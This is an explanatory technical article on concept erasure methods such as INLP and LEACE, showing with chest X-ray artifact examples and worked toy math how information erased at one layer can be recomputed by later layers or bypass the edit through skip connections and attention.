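# How information erased at one layer of a neural network returns in later layers

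## What it means to erase an artifact at one layer

Concept erasure techniques remove a chosen piece of information from the internal activity of a trained neural network. Engineers use them to stop a model from relying on information it should ignore, and researchers use them to find out whether a model relies on that information at all. Most methods edit the values computed at one layer and let the later layers run as before. The information often reappears in those later layers, even when tests at the edited layer find no trace of it.

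### An X-ray classifier and a hospital's tag

Radiology technicians place a small metal token on the patient during a chest X-ray, in the corner of the image, to mark left or right. The token looks different from hospital to hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained image networks on films from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and tested them on films from a third, in Indiana. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films and 1.2% of the NIH films, so ranking films by hospital alone reached an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a random film with the disease gets a higher score than a random film without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The network trained on films from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931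 on new films from those hospitals and 0.815 on the Indiana films.

A separate network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct on 99.95% of the NIH films and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai films, and heat maps showed that it had learned to detect the token. To test whether pneumonia classifiers use such cues, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. The network scored 0.739 on films from those hospitals and 0.732 on films from Indiana when the pneumonia rates were equal, but 0.899 and 0.641 when nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai.

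That is indirect evidence about the marker itself. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested its effect directly in COVID-19 classifiers. They swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative film. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, and changed significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

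An *artifact* is a feature, like the tag, that predicts the label by accident and that the model should not use. Medical imaging has many artifacts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists scanner manufacturer, surgical skin markings and chest drains among the documented cases. Newer and larger models still use artifacts. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports a model that sorted normal from abnormal chest films partly by a concept named "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and EKG leads.

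Suppose a classifier's pneumonia score rises whenever Mount Sinai's tag appears in the corner of an X-ray. Its owner wants to remove the tag's influence without collecting new X-rays and retraining. In erasure studies, a *concept* is any labelled property of the input that someone tries to remove, so the tag is a concept. Many of these studies work on language, where the concept may be a word's part of speech.

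### Layers, directions and probes

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in numbers, combines them using learned weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result on. The vector of numbers a layer produces for an input is called the layer's *activation*. An image network produces one vector for each position in a coarse grid over the image, and a language model produces one for each token (a word or piece of a word).

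It is more useful to think of a concept as a direction in the space of activations than as a single number in an activation, because no one number need represent the tag. Films with the tag lie further along this direction than films without it. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) cites interpretability research that supports this view as its case for linear methods. If u is a unit vector along the tag direction and h is a film's activation, the dot product h·u gives the film's position along that direction.

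Researchers usually find such directions with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the activations while the network stays frozen. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) attached 17 of them to a 50-layer image network for chest X-rays, one after each of its 16 building blocks and one at the end. They trained the probes to predict disease, then compared the probes' confidence on patients with and without a suspected artifact. In the comparison by chest drain, confidence stayed low over the first 13 blocks, and the groups diverged only after that. In a comparison by scanner, confidence jumped as early as block 3, but one scanner's films also had an "R" marker in the corner, so the cause is unclear. An artifact may thus start to affect disease predictions early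 or late in the network, which matters when choosing a layer to edit. Erasure studies mostly train the probe on the concept itself, and test whether it can distinguish tagged films from untagged ones.

The network that Pedersen and colleagues probed belongs to a design from He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, who had found that very deep plain networks trained worse than shallower ones. Their remedy was the *skip connection*, a path that adds a block's input, unchanged, to its output:

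y = F(x) + x

Here F, the *branch*, is the computation inside the block. It only needs to learn what to add to x, and x itself always passes through the block.

In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, each layer takes its input from a running sum and adds its output back in. This sum is the original input vector plus the output of every layer so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call it the *residual stream* in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

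### Projecting a direction out

The simplest edit removes the part of an activation that lies along u:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

This is an *orthogonal projection*. Because u has length one, h′·u = h·u − h·u = 0, so every film now sits at the same point on the tag axis. The projection leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged, and applying it again has no further effect. Removing several directions means subtracting the part of h that lies in the subspace they span.

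The hard part is choosing u. In *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced, probes do the choosing:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Project the activations onto the probe's nullspace, the set of vectors to which its weights assign zero. The probe now gives every input the same answer.
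3. Train a new probe on the projected activations and project again.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the commonest label, and combine all the projections into one matrix.

A two-coordinate example shows why the first round isn't enough. Suppose half the films carry the tag, which adds 1 to each coordinate of the activations. Other differences between films add independent, normally distributed variation, with variance 1 in the first coordinate and 4 in the second. The best linear probe gives the first coordinate four times as much weight because it varies less, so the probe's direction is (4, 1). Projecting out that direction leaves a difference of (−3/17, 12/17) between the averages for tagged and untagged films, so a new probe will detect the tag. A second round removes this difference, but it also removes the only remaining dimension, and with it all other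 information about the film.

Real activations have hundreds of dimensions, so the loss is less drastic, but INLP still removes some of them. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds to remove gender from word vectors, which lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%.

### Linear guardedness and LEACE

Ravfogel and colleagues counted a concept as erased when no linear classifier could predict it more accurately than always guessing the most common value. Belrose and colleagues chose a condition that is easier to work with mathematically. They say that activations *linearly guard* a concept if no linear predictor of it achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any loss that is convex in the prediction (the standard training losses are). They proved that this holds exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. In the example,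 the mean over tagged films must equal the mean over untagged films.

If tagged and untagged films have the same average activation, no linear predictor of the tag can beat a constant guess under a convex loss. Because the loss is convex, the average loss within each group is at least the loss at the group's average prediction. Because the predictor is linear, that average prediction is its prediction at the average activation, which is the same for both groups. Giving every film that one prediction therefore does at least as well. Conversely, if the best linear predictor under the ordinary cross-entropy loss is a constant, the two groups must have the same average activation.

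A further equivalent is zero covariance between every coordinate of the activation and the label. For a yes-or-no tag on a fraction p of the films, the link is plain from the formula

Cov(h, z) = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)

where z is 1 for tagged films and 0 for the rest, and m₁ and m₀ are the two mean activations. The covariance vanishes only if the means agree.

So a linear edit guards the tag if and only if it maps the difference of the means to zero. In the toy case that difference is (1, 1), and INLP's first probe pointed in a different direction. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, had already found that projecting out the difference of the means once guarded gender about as well as the 35 rounds of INLP.

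*Least-squares concept erasure* (LEACE), the method of Belrose and colleagues, removes the same direction and disturbs the activations less. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

where μ is the mean activation. W is the whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions and its coordinates no longer correlate. P is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened directions that covary with the label, and W⁺ (the pseudoinverse of W) undoes the whitening. Step by step, LEACE centres and whitens the activation, picks out the component that goes with the concept, converts that component back to the original scale, and subtracts it from x.

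In the original coordinates, LEACE is generally an oblique projection. Guardedness requires a particular direction to be mapped to zero but doesn't determine where other points land. Both an orthogonal projection and LEACE move each point along the removed direction. The orthogonal projection moves it to the subspace perpendicular to that direction, while LEACE moves it to the subspace that minimizes the mean squared change. In the toy case, both edits remove (1, 1), but the orthogonal projection moves activations by a mean squared distance of 3 and LEACE by 2.1.

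Compared with INLP, LEACE spares even more dimensions. In a test on BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words, Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags from one layer. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP had removed 360 after 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one. To erase a hospital tag with two values, LEACE removes only one dimension.

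LEACE and INLP guarantee nothing against nonlinear readers of the activations, for which *MANCE* (2026) lists a separate group of erasers.

### The random-subspace control

Deleting directions from a network's activations tends to do some harm, whatever the directions encode. If the X-ray classifier gets worse after the edit, it may have relied on the tag, or the edit may have damaged something else. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, separated these possibilities by repeating each edit with the same number of randomly chosen directions.

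Their results on BERT show why the comparison with random directions matters. Unedited, the model predicted the right word 94.12% of the time. INLP needed 264 directions to remove coarse part of speech, and accuracy fell to 61.92%. Removing 264 random directions left it at 89.65%, so most of the fall came from the content of the directions. For grammatical dependency labels, INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and accuracy fell to 7.05%. Removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12.31%, so most of this fall came from the number of directions removed.

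By contrast, erasing information about the ends of phrases did not hurt the model's performance, even though a probe identified them with 83.09% accuracy, against 58.51% for always guessing the most common label. A concept can be easy to read from an activation even if the model doesn't use it at that point, so a successful probe for the hospital tag would not by itself show that the tag affects the diagnosis.

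The control also works when probe accuracy is the outcome. In the two cases reported in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026), fresh linear probes had balanced accuracies of 0.893 and 0.927 after one random direction was removed, compared with 0.663 and 0.730 after one-direction LEACE. But the control matches only the number of directions removed, not the amount of variation along them, so a concept that occupies directions with unusually high variation can still look more important than it is.

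### What the later layers contain, and where it came from

Suppose the owner of the X-ray classifier fits LEACE to the activations of layer k, applies it there, and runs all later layers without further edits. This is *single-layer erasure*, whereas concept scrubbing erases at every layer in turn. How much information about the tag do the activations from layer k+1 onward contain, and where did it come from? If a probe at a later layer detects the tag, there are three possible explanations, and each needs a different fix: a better eraser, another erasure at a later layer, or an edit in a different place.

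The edit may not have removed the tag completely at layer k. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolates this possibility by applying LEACE to the final output of X-ray encoders, where no later layer can restore anything. The erased concept was the presence of a chest tube, which appeared in 1,423 of 19,237 films and was strongly associated with a collapsed lung. On the films used for fitting, a linear probe for the tube scored an AUC of exactly 0.5, as LEACE guarantees. On new films, the best classifier tried, linear or not, reached 0.804. Much of that may not reflect incomplete erasure, since the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUC of 0.886. But among films with the same diagnosis, the best classifier still reached 0.771, and a linear one reached 0.606.

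Sampling error explains some of the linear remainder. LEACE equalises the means of the fitting sample, and the gap that survives on new data grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with the number of fitting examples. The rest follows from a theorem that He, Li and colleagues prove, which applies to every artifact because artifacts are by definition correlated with the label. For example, tagged films include more pneumonia patients. If tagged and untagged films have the same average activations after erasure, but sick and healthy patients still have different averages, then tagged and untagged films must differ on average within at least one diagnosis to offset the extra pneumonia cases. That difference is a linear trace of the tag. A single probe over all the fitting films will miss it, so a careful check uses new films and also tests within each diagnosis.

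Another explanation is *re-derivation*, in which linear probes can no longer detect the tag at layer k after the edit, but later layers recompute it from the remaining information. These layers cannot create information about a film, so if everything they receive has passed through the edit, the edited activation must still have contained the tag in a form that a linear probe does not detect. X-ray films contain many cues that could allow this. When Zech and colleagues examined 100 NIH films, an average of 35.7 out of 49 image regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, and most of these regions were far from the metal token. Whether a given classifier recombines such cues after an edit has to be measured. Re-derivation is indicated when a linear probe fails on new films directly after the edit but succeeds some layers later.

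In a *bypass*, the tag reaches later layers along a path that the edit did not touch, so those layers do not recompute it. Skip connections provide such paths. If a block outputs F(x) + x, applying the erasing edit E to the branch alone gives E(F(x)) + x, and any trace of the tag in x remains. Applying E after the addition gives E(F(x) + x), which edits the whole sum. Transformers have a second kind of path because their attention layers copy information between token positions. If the edit covers only some positions, the others can supply the concept again. A probe on the edited vector cannot detect either route. To find them, one has to trace every path from the input to the later layer and check whether the edit covers it.

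## Why later layers can recompute what a projection removed

We assume for now that the edit covers every path, so a hospital tag that reappears at layer k+3 has been re-derived. Whether that sounds impossible depends on what we mean by "information".

### Later layers cannot create information

In Shannon's theory, the *mutual information* I(X; Z) is the number of bits that X reveals about Z. For a tag that half the films carry, it lies between 0 and 1. The *data processing inequality* says that no computation on X can raise it. For any function t,

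I(t(X); Z) ≤ I(X; Z)

Since t(X) is computed from X, X and t(X) together contain exactly as much information about Z as X alone. They also contain at least as much as t(X) alone, so t(X) can't contain more information about Z than X does.

Later layers are computed from the edited activation at layer k, so they can't contain more information about the tag than it does. Alain and Bengio (2016) start from the same principle in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. In their example, a network decides whether a picture of the savannah shows a lion. The image contains at most one bit of information about the answer, and no layer can add more. Yet the linear classifiers they trained on deeper layers predicted the target labels better than those trained on earlier layers.

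The inequality also implies that the tag cannot return if tagged and untagged films have identical distributions of edited activations. The mutual information is then zero, and it stays zero however many layers follow. This happens in the previous section's two-coordinate example, where the tag only shifted the mean, so equalising the means made the two distributions identical. Later layers can recompute the tag only if the groups differ in something besides their means.

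In language models, different prompts nearly always produce different activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for decoder-only transformers, which process text from left to right. With probability one over the random starting weights, such a model gives any two different prompts different activations at the last token, and training preserves this. The researchers also checked about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same activation.

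Distinct activations usually remain distinct after a projection. Two become identical only if their difference lies entirely within the removed subspace, which is unlikely when the edit removes one dimension, or 17, out of hundreds. The activations therefore usually keep all their mutual information with a concept that the prompt fully determines. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof assumes a finite vocabulary and smooth activation functions, and they leave vision transformers as an open problem, so it does not establish whether the same is true of X-ray classifiers.

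Mutual information measures what a reader with unlimited computing power could learn from the activations, but the later layers of a network can do only a limited amount of computation. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, a small language model, the activations determine the input text and the difficulty is computing it efficiently. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered 20-token prompts exactly from one layer of GPT-2, in 28 seconds on average, by trying candidate tokens at each position until the resulting activation matched. A handful of remaining layers cannot run such a search, so re-derivation depends on how much of the surviving information those layers can use.

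### Usable information can grow

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a measure for this. Choose a family V of predictors that the reader is allowed to use, such as all logistic regressions. Each predictor f turns an input into probabilities for the values of Z. The uncertainty that remains after seeing X is the lowest expected log loss in the family:

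H_V(Z | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[X](Z)]

The *V-information* from X to Z is the improvement over the best prediction made without seeing X:

I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. For smaller families, the data processing inequality no longer holds. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. With unlimited computing power, the ciphertext reveals as much as the plain text, but with only a family of ordinary language-processing functions, it reveals almost nothing until a function t decrypts it. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about learned features, which create no information but can make existing information more usable.

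When V is the family of logistic regressions, activations that linearly guard a concept have zero V-information about it. LEACE reduces this V-information to zero but doesn't guarantee any reduction in mutual information. The next layer's nonlinear function can then raise the V-information again.

### Recovering a tag from two signs

The smallest example needs three coordinates. Let z be +1 for films with the tag and −1 for films without it. Let s be another fair sign, independent of z, for example +1 for bright films and −1 for dark ones. The activation is

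h = (z, s, zs)

where the third coordinate is the product of the other two. All three coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and only the first has a mean that depends on the tag. INLP's first probe, the difference of the means and LEACE therefore all pick out the first coordinate. Removing it leaves (s, zs).

For tagged films, zs equals s, so the remaining pair is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), each half the time. For untagged films it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both groups have mean (0, 0), so the pair is linearly guarded. But consider the sum of the two coordinates:

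s + zs = s(1 + z)

It is 2 or −2 for tagged films and 0 for untagged ones, so

z = |s + zs| − 1

A ReLU unit passes positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Computing the absolute value takes two of these units, because |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a), so a single layer with two units can restore the tag perfectly.

The weights in this example don't need to be well chosen. A single ReLU unit with arbitrary weights a and b and no constant term computes ReLU(as + bzs). Its average output is |a + b|/2 over tagged films and |a − b|/2 over untagged ones. These averages differ unless a or b is zero, so for almost any weights, a linear probe on the unit's output will beat a constant guess. A probe that succeeds one layer after an edit therefore does not by itself show that the network learned to compute the tag.

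### What a classifier on guarded activations can leak

If the edit comes at the last layer, only a linear classifier follows it. Many earlier studies assumed that such a classifier could not recover a concept that no linear probe can find. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) proved this for classifiers with two outputs, under a condition, and disproved it for classifiers with more than two.

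In the two-output case, suppose a linear classifier decides between pneumonia and no pneumonia, and a second one predicts the tag from that decision alone. The second classifier can only copy the decision, reverse it or ignore it. In each case the pair is equivalent to a single linear classifier of the tag, and by assumption no such classifier succeeds.

The condition concerns what "succeeds" means. The theorem uses classifiers that round their probabilities to one of two fixed values, so their loss depends only on how often they are right. The condition therefore requires that no linear classifier predict the tag from the activations more accurately than a constant guess. LEACE doesn't guarantee this. It gives the two groups equal means, so every linear score has the same average in both, but one group can still exceed a threshold more often. In the example above, the rule "s + zs is greater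 than 1" selects half of the tagged films and no untagged ones. A two-output diagnosis with those weights would leak the tag even though the activations linearly guard it.

With four outputs, the tag can leak completely. The four possible values of (s, zs) lie one in each quadrant of the plane, the arrangement Ravfogel and colleagues use for their counterexample. The four classes can have the weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), all multiplied by a large number. The softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities, then puts nearly all the probability on the class for the point's quadrant. The first and third classes contain only tagged films and the other two only untagged ones, so the predicted class reveals the tag. Ravfogel and colleagues prove the general version for any data that linear boundaries can divide into regions that each contain only one value of the concept.

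They also tested this on BERT's representations of short biographies, from which an eraser had removed gender. Linear classifiers could then beat the majority guess by at most 2 percentage points. But a softmax classifier with 4 to 8 classes, trained together with a second classifier to reveal gender, recovered it perfectly. The amount of leakage depended on the training target. In the two-output tests, classifiers trained to predict a profession leaked much less than classifiers trained to leak gender. The geometry of the counterexample is the same for any concept, whether an X-ray artifact or gender in a biography, and real networks contain softmaxes in every attention layer as well as at the output.

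### Equal means and 90% accuracy

Artifacts seldom come alone. Suppose the hospital that uses the tag also crops its films in a particular way, and let c be a sign that agrees with z on 90% of films. The activation is

h = (z, c)

Deleting the first coordinate leaves c, which predicts the tag 90% of the time. A linear probe will still detect the tag, because c averages 0.8 on tagged films and −0.8 on untagged ones.

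LEACE does better by its own standard. The only combinations of z and c that are uncorrelated with z are multiples of

u = c − 0.8z

so LEACE sets the first coordinate to zero and replaces the second with u. On tagged films, u is 0.2 when the cropping agrees with the tag (90% of the time) and −1.8 when it does not (10%). The average is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1.8 = 0. On untagged films all signs flip, and the average is again zero. The means are equal and u is linearly guarded.

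Logistic regression therefore gives u a weight of 0, because any other weight raises the average log loss. A weight of 1, for example, lowers the loss slightly on 90% of films but raises it a lot on the rest, so the average rises from 0.693, the loss of a coin-flip guess, to 0.734. Yet the sign of u equals c, so the rule "tagged if u is positive" is right on 90% of films.

A nonlinear predictor does better still, since the four possible values of u belong to different cases. The size of u shows whether the cropping agrees with the tag, and its sign shows which way the cropping points. Two ReLU units and a linear term recover the tag exactly:

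z = 6.25 ReLU(u + 0.2) − 6.25 ReLU(u − 0.2) − 1.25u − 1.25

Substituting −1.8, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.8 gives 1, −1, 1 and −1, as it should.

LEACE leaves more information about the tag than plain deletion does. It subtracts 0.8z from c, so a linear probe can't detect the correlation, but the size of what remains now depends on z. The table compares the activations from both examples. The second column is V-information for logistic regression, the third is the accuracy of the best linear rule with a threshold, and the last is mutual information.

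| Activation | Linear V-information | Best linear accuracy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (z, s, zs), unedited | 1 bit | 100% | 1 bit |
| (s, zs), after any of the edits | 0 | 75% | 1 bit |
| (z, c), unedited | 1 bit | 100% | 1 bit |
| c, after deleting the first coordinate | 0.53 bits | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| u, after LEACE | 0 | 90% | 1 bit |

Linear guardedness guarantees something about convex loss, not accuracy. If the cropping agreed with the tag on 99% of films, LEACE would leave c − 0.98z, which is still guarded but whose sign would identify the tag 99% of the time. A linear rule cannot reach 100% accuracy, because separating the groups completely would also separate their means. Ravfogel and colleagues show that even 100% is possible if the V-information is very small rather than zero. A classifier that always gives the correct answer a probability slightly above one half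 is always right, but its log loss is almost the same as a coin flip's.

A probe trained with log loss to check an edit may stay near chance on u because changing its weights does not reduce the loss. A rule fitted for accuracy, or a later layer that happens to apply a threshold at zero, would still recover the tag. Real activations are noisier than these examples, and noise much larger than 0.2 would make the sign of u unreliable. But the examples show that a failed linear probe is not evidence that the tag is gone.

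An eraser that also stops nonlinear predictors usually has to remove more dimensions. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that a concept gets steadily harder to recover as the eraser's projection keeps fewer dimensions. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can stop every nonlinear predictor without damaging the rest of the activation, unless one knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the activation could contain the concept in encrypted form, where no feasible test would detect it.

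### Copies at other positions

So far, h has represented everything that later layers receive. In practice, an edit may cover only some token or grid positions. The data processing inequality applies to the layer as a whole, so a single position can gain information from its neighbours between one layer and the next.

*The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) observed this in unedited models. It estimated how much information the vector at each position contained about the input token there at each layer. In a model trained to fill in masked words, this information declined through most of the network and then recovered in the top two layers. Since a layer's vectors together cannot contain more information about the input than the previous layer's, the extra information must have come from other tokens in the context.

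Suppose someone erases a concept from one token's vector at layer k. In a left-to-right model, a token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, so attention can restore the concept to that token only from copies at earlier tokens. Later tokens may have copied the concept before layer k, and they keep their copies. By the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, the last token's vector almost surely identifies the entire prompt, so later tokens have at least the information from which the concept was computed.

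Many image classifiers average over their grid before the final decision. If the tag's direction is equally strong at all 49 positions of a 7-by-7 grid and the edit removes it from one, the average keeps 48/49 of the signal. Zech and colleagues found that the hospital is easy to identify from most regions of a chest film, so clearing only the corner with the metal token would leave plenty of information about the hospital elsewhere.

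Even after an edit at every position, the positions can still encode the concept jointly. Suppose the two signs from the first example are at different image patches, s at one and zs at the other. Each sign on its own is independent of the tag, so no probe can find the tag at either patch. Averaging the two patches gives (s + zs)/2, and doubling its absolute value and subtracting 1 gives z. Testing one position at a time would therefore miss the tag, but a probe with a nonlinear layer would find it in the combined vector.

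### What makes re-derivation likely

These examples prove that recovery is possible, but how likely it is in a trained network depends a good deal on whether the activation holds other cues that correlate with the concept. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) measured this redundancy in small sequence models trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string has an odd number of ones. After removing a probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on what was left, and its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 runs. In 12 of 15 combinations of task and model, at least some INLP runs reached the limit of 100 directions removed, out of 128, with new probes still above chance. Pretrained models with 768 dimensions held the target even more redundantly.

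The kind of redundancy also matters. If one coordinate is an exact copy of another, LEACE removes both, because they differ between the groups in the same way. If a cue usually agrees with the concept but not always, the cases where they disagree leave the kind of trace seen in u. Artifacts such as a hospital's tag tend to come with these imperfect cues, including cropping, exposure and the mix of patients.

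The more layers remain after the projection, the more chances the network also has to make the surviving information usable. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers* (2023) argues from theory that adding or widening hidden layers tends to make two sets of points easier to separate with a linear boundary, though the effect weakens once the sets are easy to separate. The analysis uses layers with random weights, so some of this improvement needs no training.

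Erased information can return more fully when the erasure comes earlier in the network. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, added the weight changes from two separate fine-tunings, for example on code and on safety, to one 28-layer language model. At each layer, Zhu computed the part of the activation that the two fine-tunings produce only in combination, then erased it at a single depth. After erasure at depth 3 or 8, this part returned to 1.00 or 0.99 of its original size by the end of the network, pointing in almost the same direction. It returned to 0.94 after erasure at depth 14 and to 0.84 after erasure at depth 20. Only late erasures had a lasting effect on the output.

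Zhu erased an interaction between two fine-tunings, without using a label or a probe, so the figures do not carry over to artifacts, but the mechanism is still instructive. The edit left each fine-tuning's separate effect in place, and the later layers kept combining the two effects as before. Zhu found no sign that the network specifically counteracted the edit.

However, a model does not strictly need later blocks to keep using the target after a projection. In one of Jiang's runs, INLP removed 23 directions after the last of four blocks, and a new linear probe scored 51.4%, where chance is 50%. The model still solved its task as well as before. Either the little computation that remained could use the target in a nonlinear form, or the probe's log loss hid a usable threshold, as it does for u.

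The training objective determines which of the possible computations a network performs. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* found that token identity returned in masked-word models but declined in models trained to predict the next word. This suggests that a network recovers the information its training task rewards. Filling in masked words rewards working out the token at a given position from its context, and predicting the next word does not.

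Training rewarded computing an artifact such as the tag to the extent that it helped predict the diagnosis. But it never rewarded computing the tag from edited activations, because there were none during training. Later layers are therefore more likely to complete a computation that earlier layers had begun than to compensate for the edit in a new way. This makes early edits riskier. In the X-ray network that Pedersen and colleagues probed, chest drains affected the confidence of disease predictions only in the last few blocks. An eraser at block 5 of such a network might remove little information about the drain and leave intact the lines and edges that later blocks combine to represent it.

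## How skip connections carry information past an edit

The previous section assumed that all input to the later layers passes through the edit. In a network with skip connections, that is true for only some edits, and the hospital tag can bypass the others. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) describes skip connections as a core design principle of both convolutional networks and transformers.

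### The stream as a running sum

Let h(l) be the stream after l blocks. The next block adds the output of its branch F:

h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

Each block has its own branch. Substituting the formula into itself, from the input h(0) up to block L, gives

h(L) = h(0) + F₁(h(0)) + F₂(h(1)) + … + F_L(h(L−1))

The terms after h(0) are the blocks' *writes*. We can also start the sum at a middle block k, in which case h(k) stands for everything up to that point. Taking the dot product with the tag direction u shows that the tag adds up in the same way:

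h(L)·u = h(k)·u + F_{k+1}(h(k))·u + … + F_L(h(L−1))·u

To cancel an earlier write, a block must add the negative of that write to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads in language models do this, which frees up room in the stream.

*Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) derives this sum and the two conditions it needs. The skip connection must pass its input on unchanged, and no further function may act on the result of the addition. Standard transformers meet both conditions. In the original ResNet, the sum is only approximate because a ReLU follows each addition. The sum also doesn't strictly hold across the few blocks that reduce the image resolution, because their skip connections have to change the size of the activation. The paper moves the ReLU into the branch, which makes the sum exact between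 those blocks.

Weaker skip connections would let less of the tag through. If each one halved its input, a value of 2.0 would shrink to 0.5 after two blocks. But networks with weaker skip connections train badly. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, a 110-layer ResNet had a test error of 6.61%. The error rose to 12.35% when He and colleagues halved the outputs of both the skip connections and the branches, and exceeded 20% when they halved only those of the skip connections.

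### Where an edit can sit

Suppose that after block 3 the stream holds 2.0 along u for films with the tag and 0 for films without it. Blocks 4 and 5 each add 0.5 along u for tagged films, which they compute from a correlated feature, such as how the hospital crops its films. The stream holds this feature in a direction v perpendicular to u. The edit E is the orthogonal projection that removes u. The table shows how much of the tag lies along u after block 5.

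| Place of the edit | From block 3 + block 4 + block 5 | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.0 + 0.5 + 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Stream after block 3 | 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Input of block 4's branch | 2.0 + 0.5 + 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Output of block 4's branch | 2.0 + 0 + 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Stream after each of blocks 3, 4 and 5 | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 |

Replacing h(3) with E(h(3)) in the stream removes the whole 2.0, and nothing bypasses the edit. Blocks 4 and 5 re-derive the 1.0 at the end from v, which the projection left unchanged. LEACE would do better here because it also equalises the averages of tagged and untagged films along v. If the two blocks used v linearly, their writes would then no longer differ on average between the two groups, though a nonlinear use of v could still restore a difference. In some designs, information can bypass an edit to the stream. For example, Huginn, a language model that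 runs the same blocks repeatedly, feeds the input back in each time.

**A branch's input.** The stream is now h(3) + F(E(h(3))), and the skip connection carries the full 2.0 past the edit. Block 4 can no longer use u, but in this example it never did. If it had computed its 0.5 from u, the final value would be 2.5. Researchers can use this placement to test whether a particular block uses a direction, but it doesn't remove the direction from the stream. Even if they edit every branch's input, the output layer will still receive the 2.0 unless they edit its input too. Concept scrubbing, the procedure from *LEACE*, edits every block's input this way, immediately after normalisation.

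Normalisation can carry a trace of the tag. Transformers rescale the stream before each branch, dividing it by a measure of the typical size of its coordinates. Suppose the squared length of a film's activation, apart from u, is 12. The tag's component of 2.0 along u raises this to 16, so after the division the rest of the activation is about 13% smaller than it would be without the tag. Projecting out u prevents this shrinkage only if it is done before the division.

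If the edit E is applied to a branch's output, the stream becomes h(3) + E(F(h(3))), so everything already in the stream bypasses the edit. This placement can still work if the concept reaches the output through only a few branches. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, found such a case in CLIP, a model that classifies an image by finding the caption that fits it best. They wrote CLIP's final image vector as a sum of contributions from its layers and attention heads, then replaced selected contributions with their averages over many images. Accuracy hardly changed when they replaced the contributions of all attention layers except the last four. Replacing those of every non-attention branch lowered accuracy from 75.25% to 74.12% in one version of CLIP.

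Gandelsman and colleagues then tried to stop CLIP from relying on the background when classifying birds. The Waterbirds dataset shows water birds and land birds against backgrounds of water or land, and models tend to misclassify water birds on land. They identified the heads that specialise in location and averaged out their contributions. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 47.7% to 72.9%, while averaging out ten random heads gave 57.7% in the best of five tries. In a larger version of CLIP, accuracy rose only from 37.2% to 43.3%. The edit changed only what these heads contributed directly to the final vector, and the other layers still received the heads' original outputs, so the experiment does not test whether later blocks would have restored the background information.

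### Editing one token position

An attention head adds information from other positions to the stream at position t:

h_t(l+1) = h_t(l) + Σ_s a_ts M h_s(l)

The attention weight a_ts sets how much the head copies from position s to position t, and the matrix M sets what it copies and the direction it writes in. So if an edit removes a concept only from h_t, attention can restore it from other positions, possibly in a new direction. If the concept lies along u at position s, the head writes it along Mu at position t, where a probe that measures only along u could miss it.

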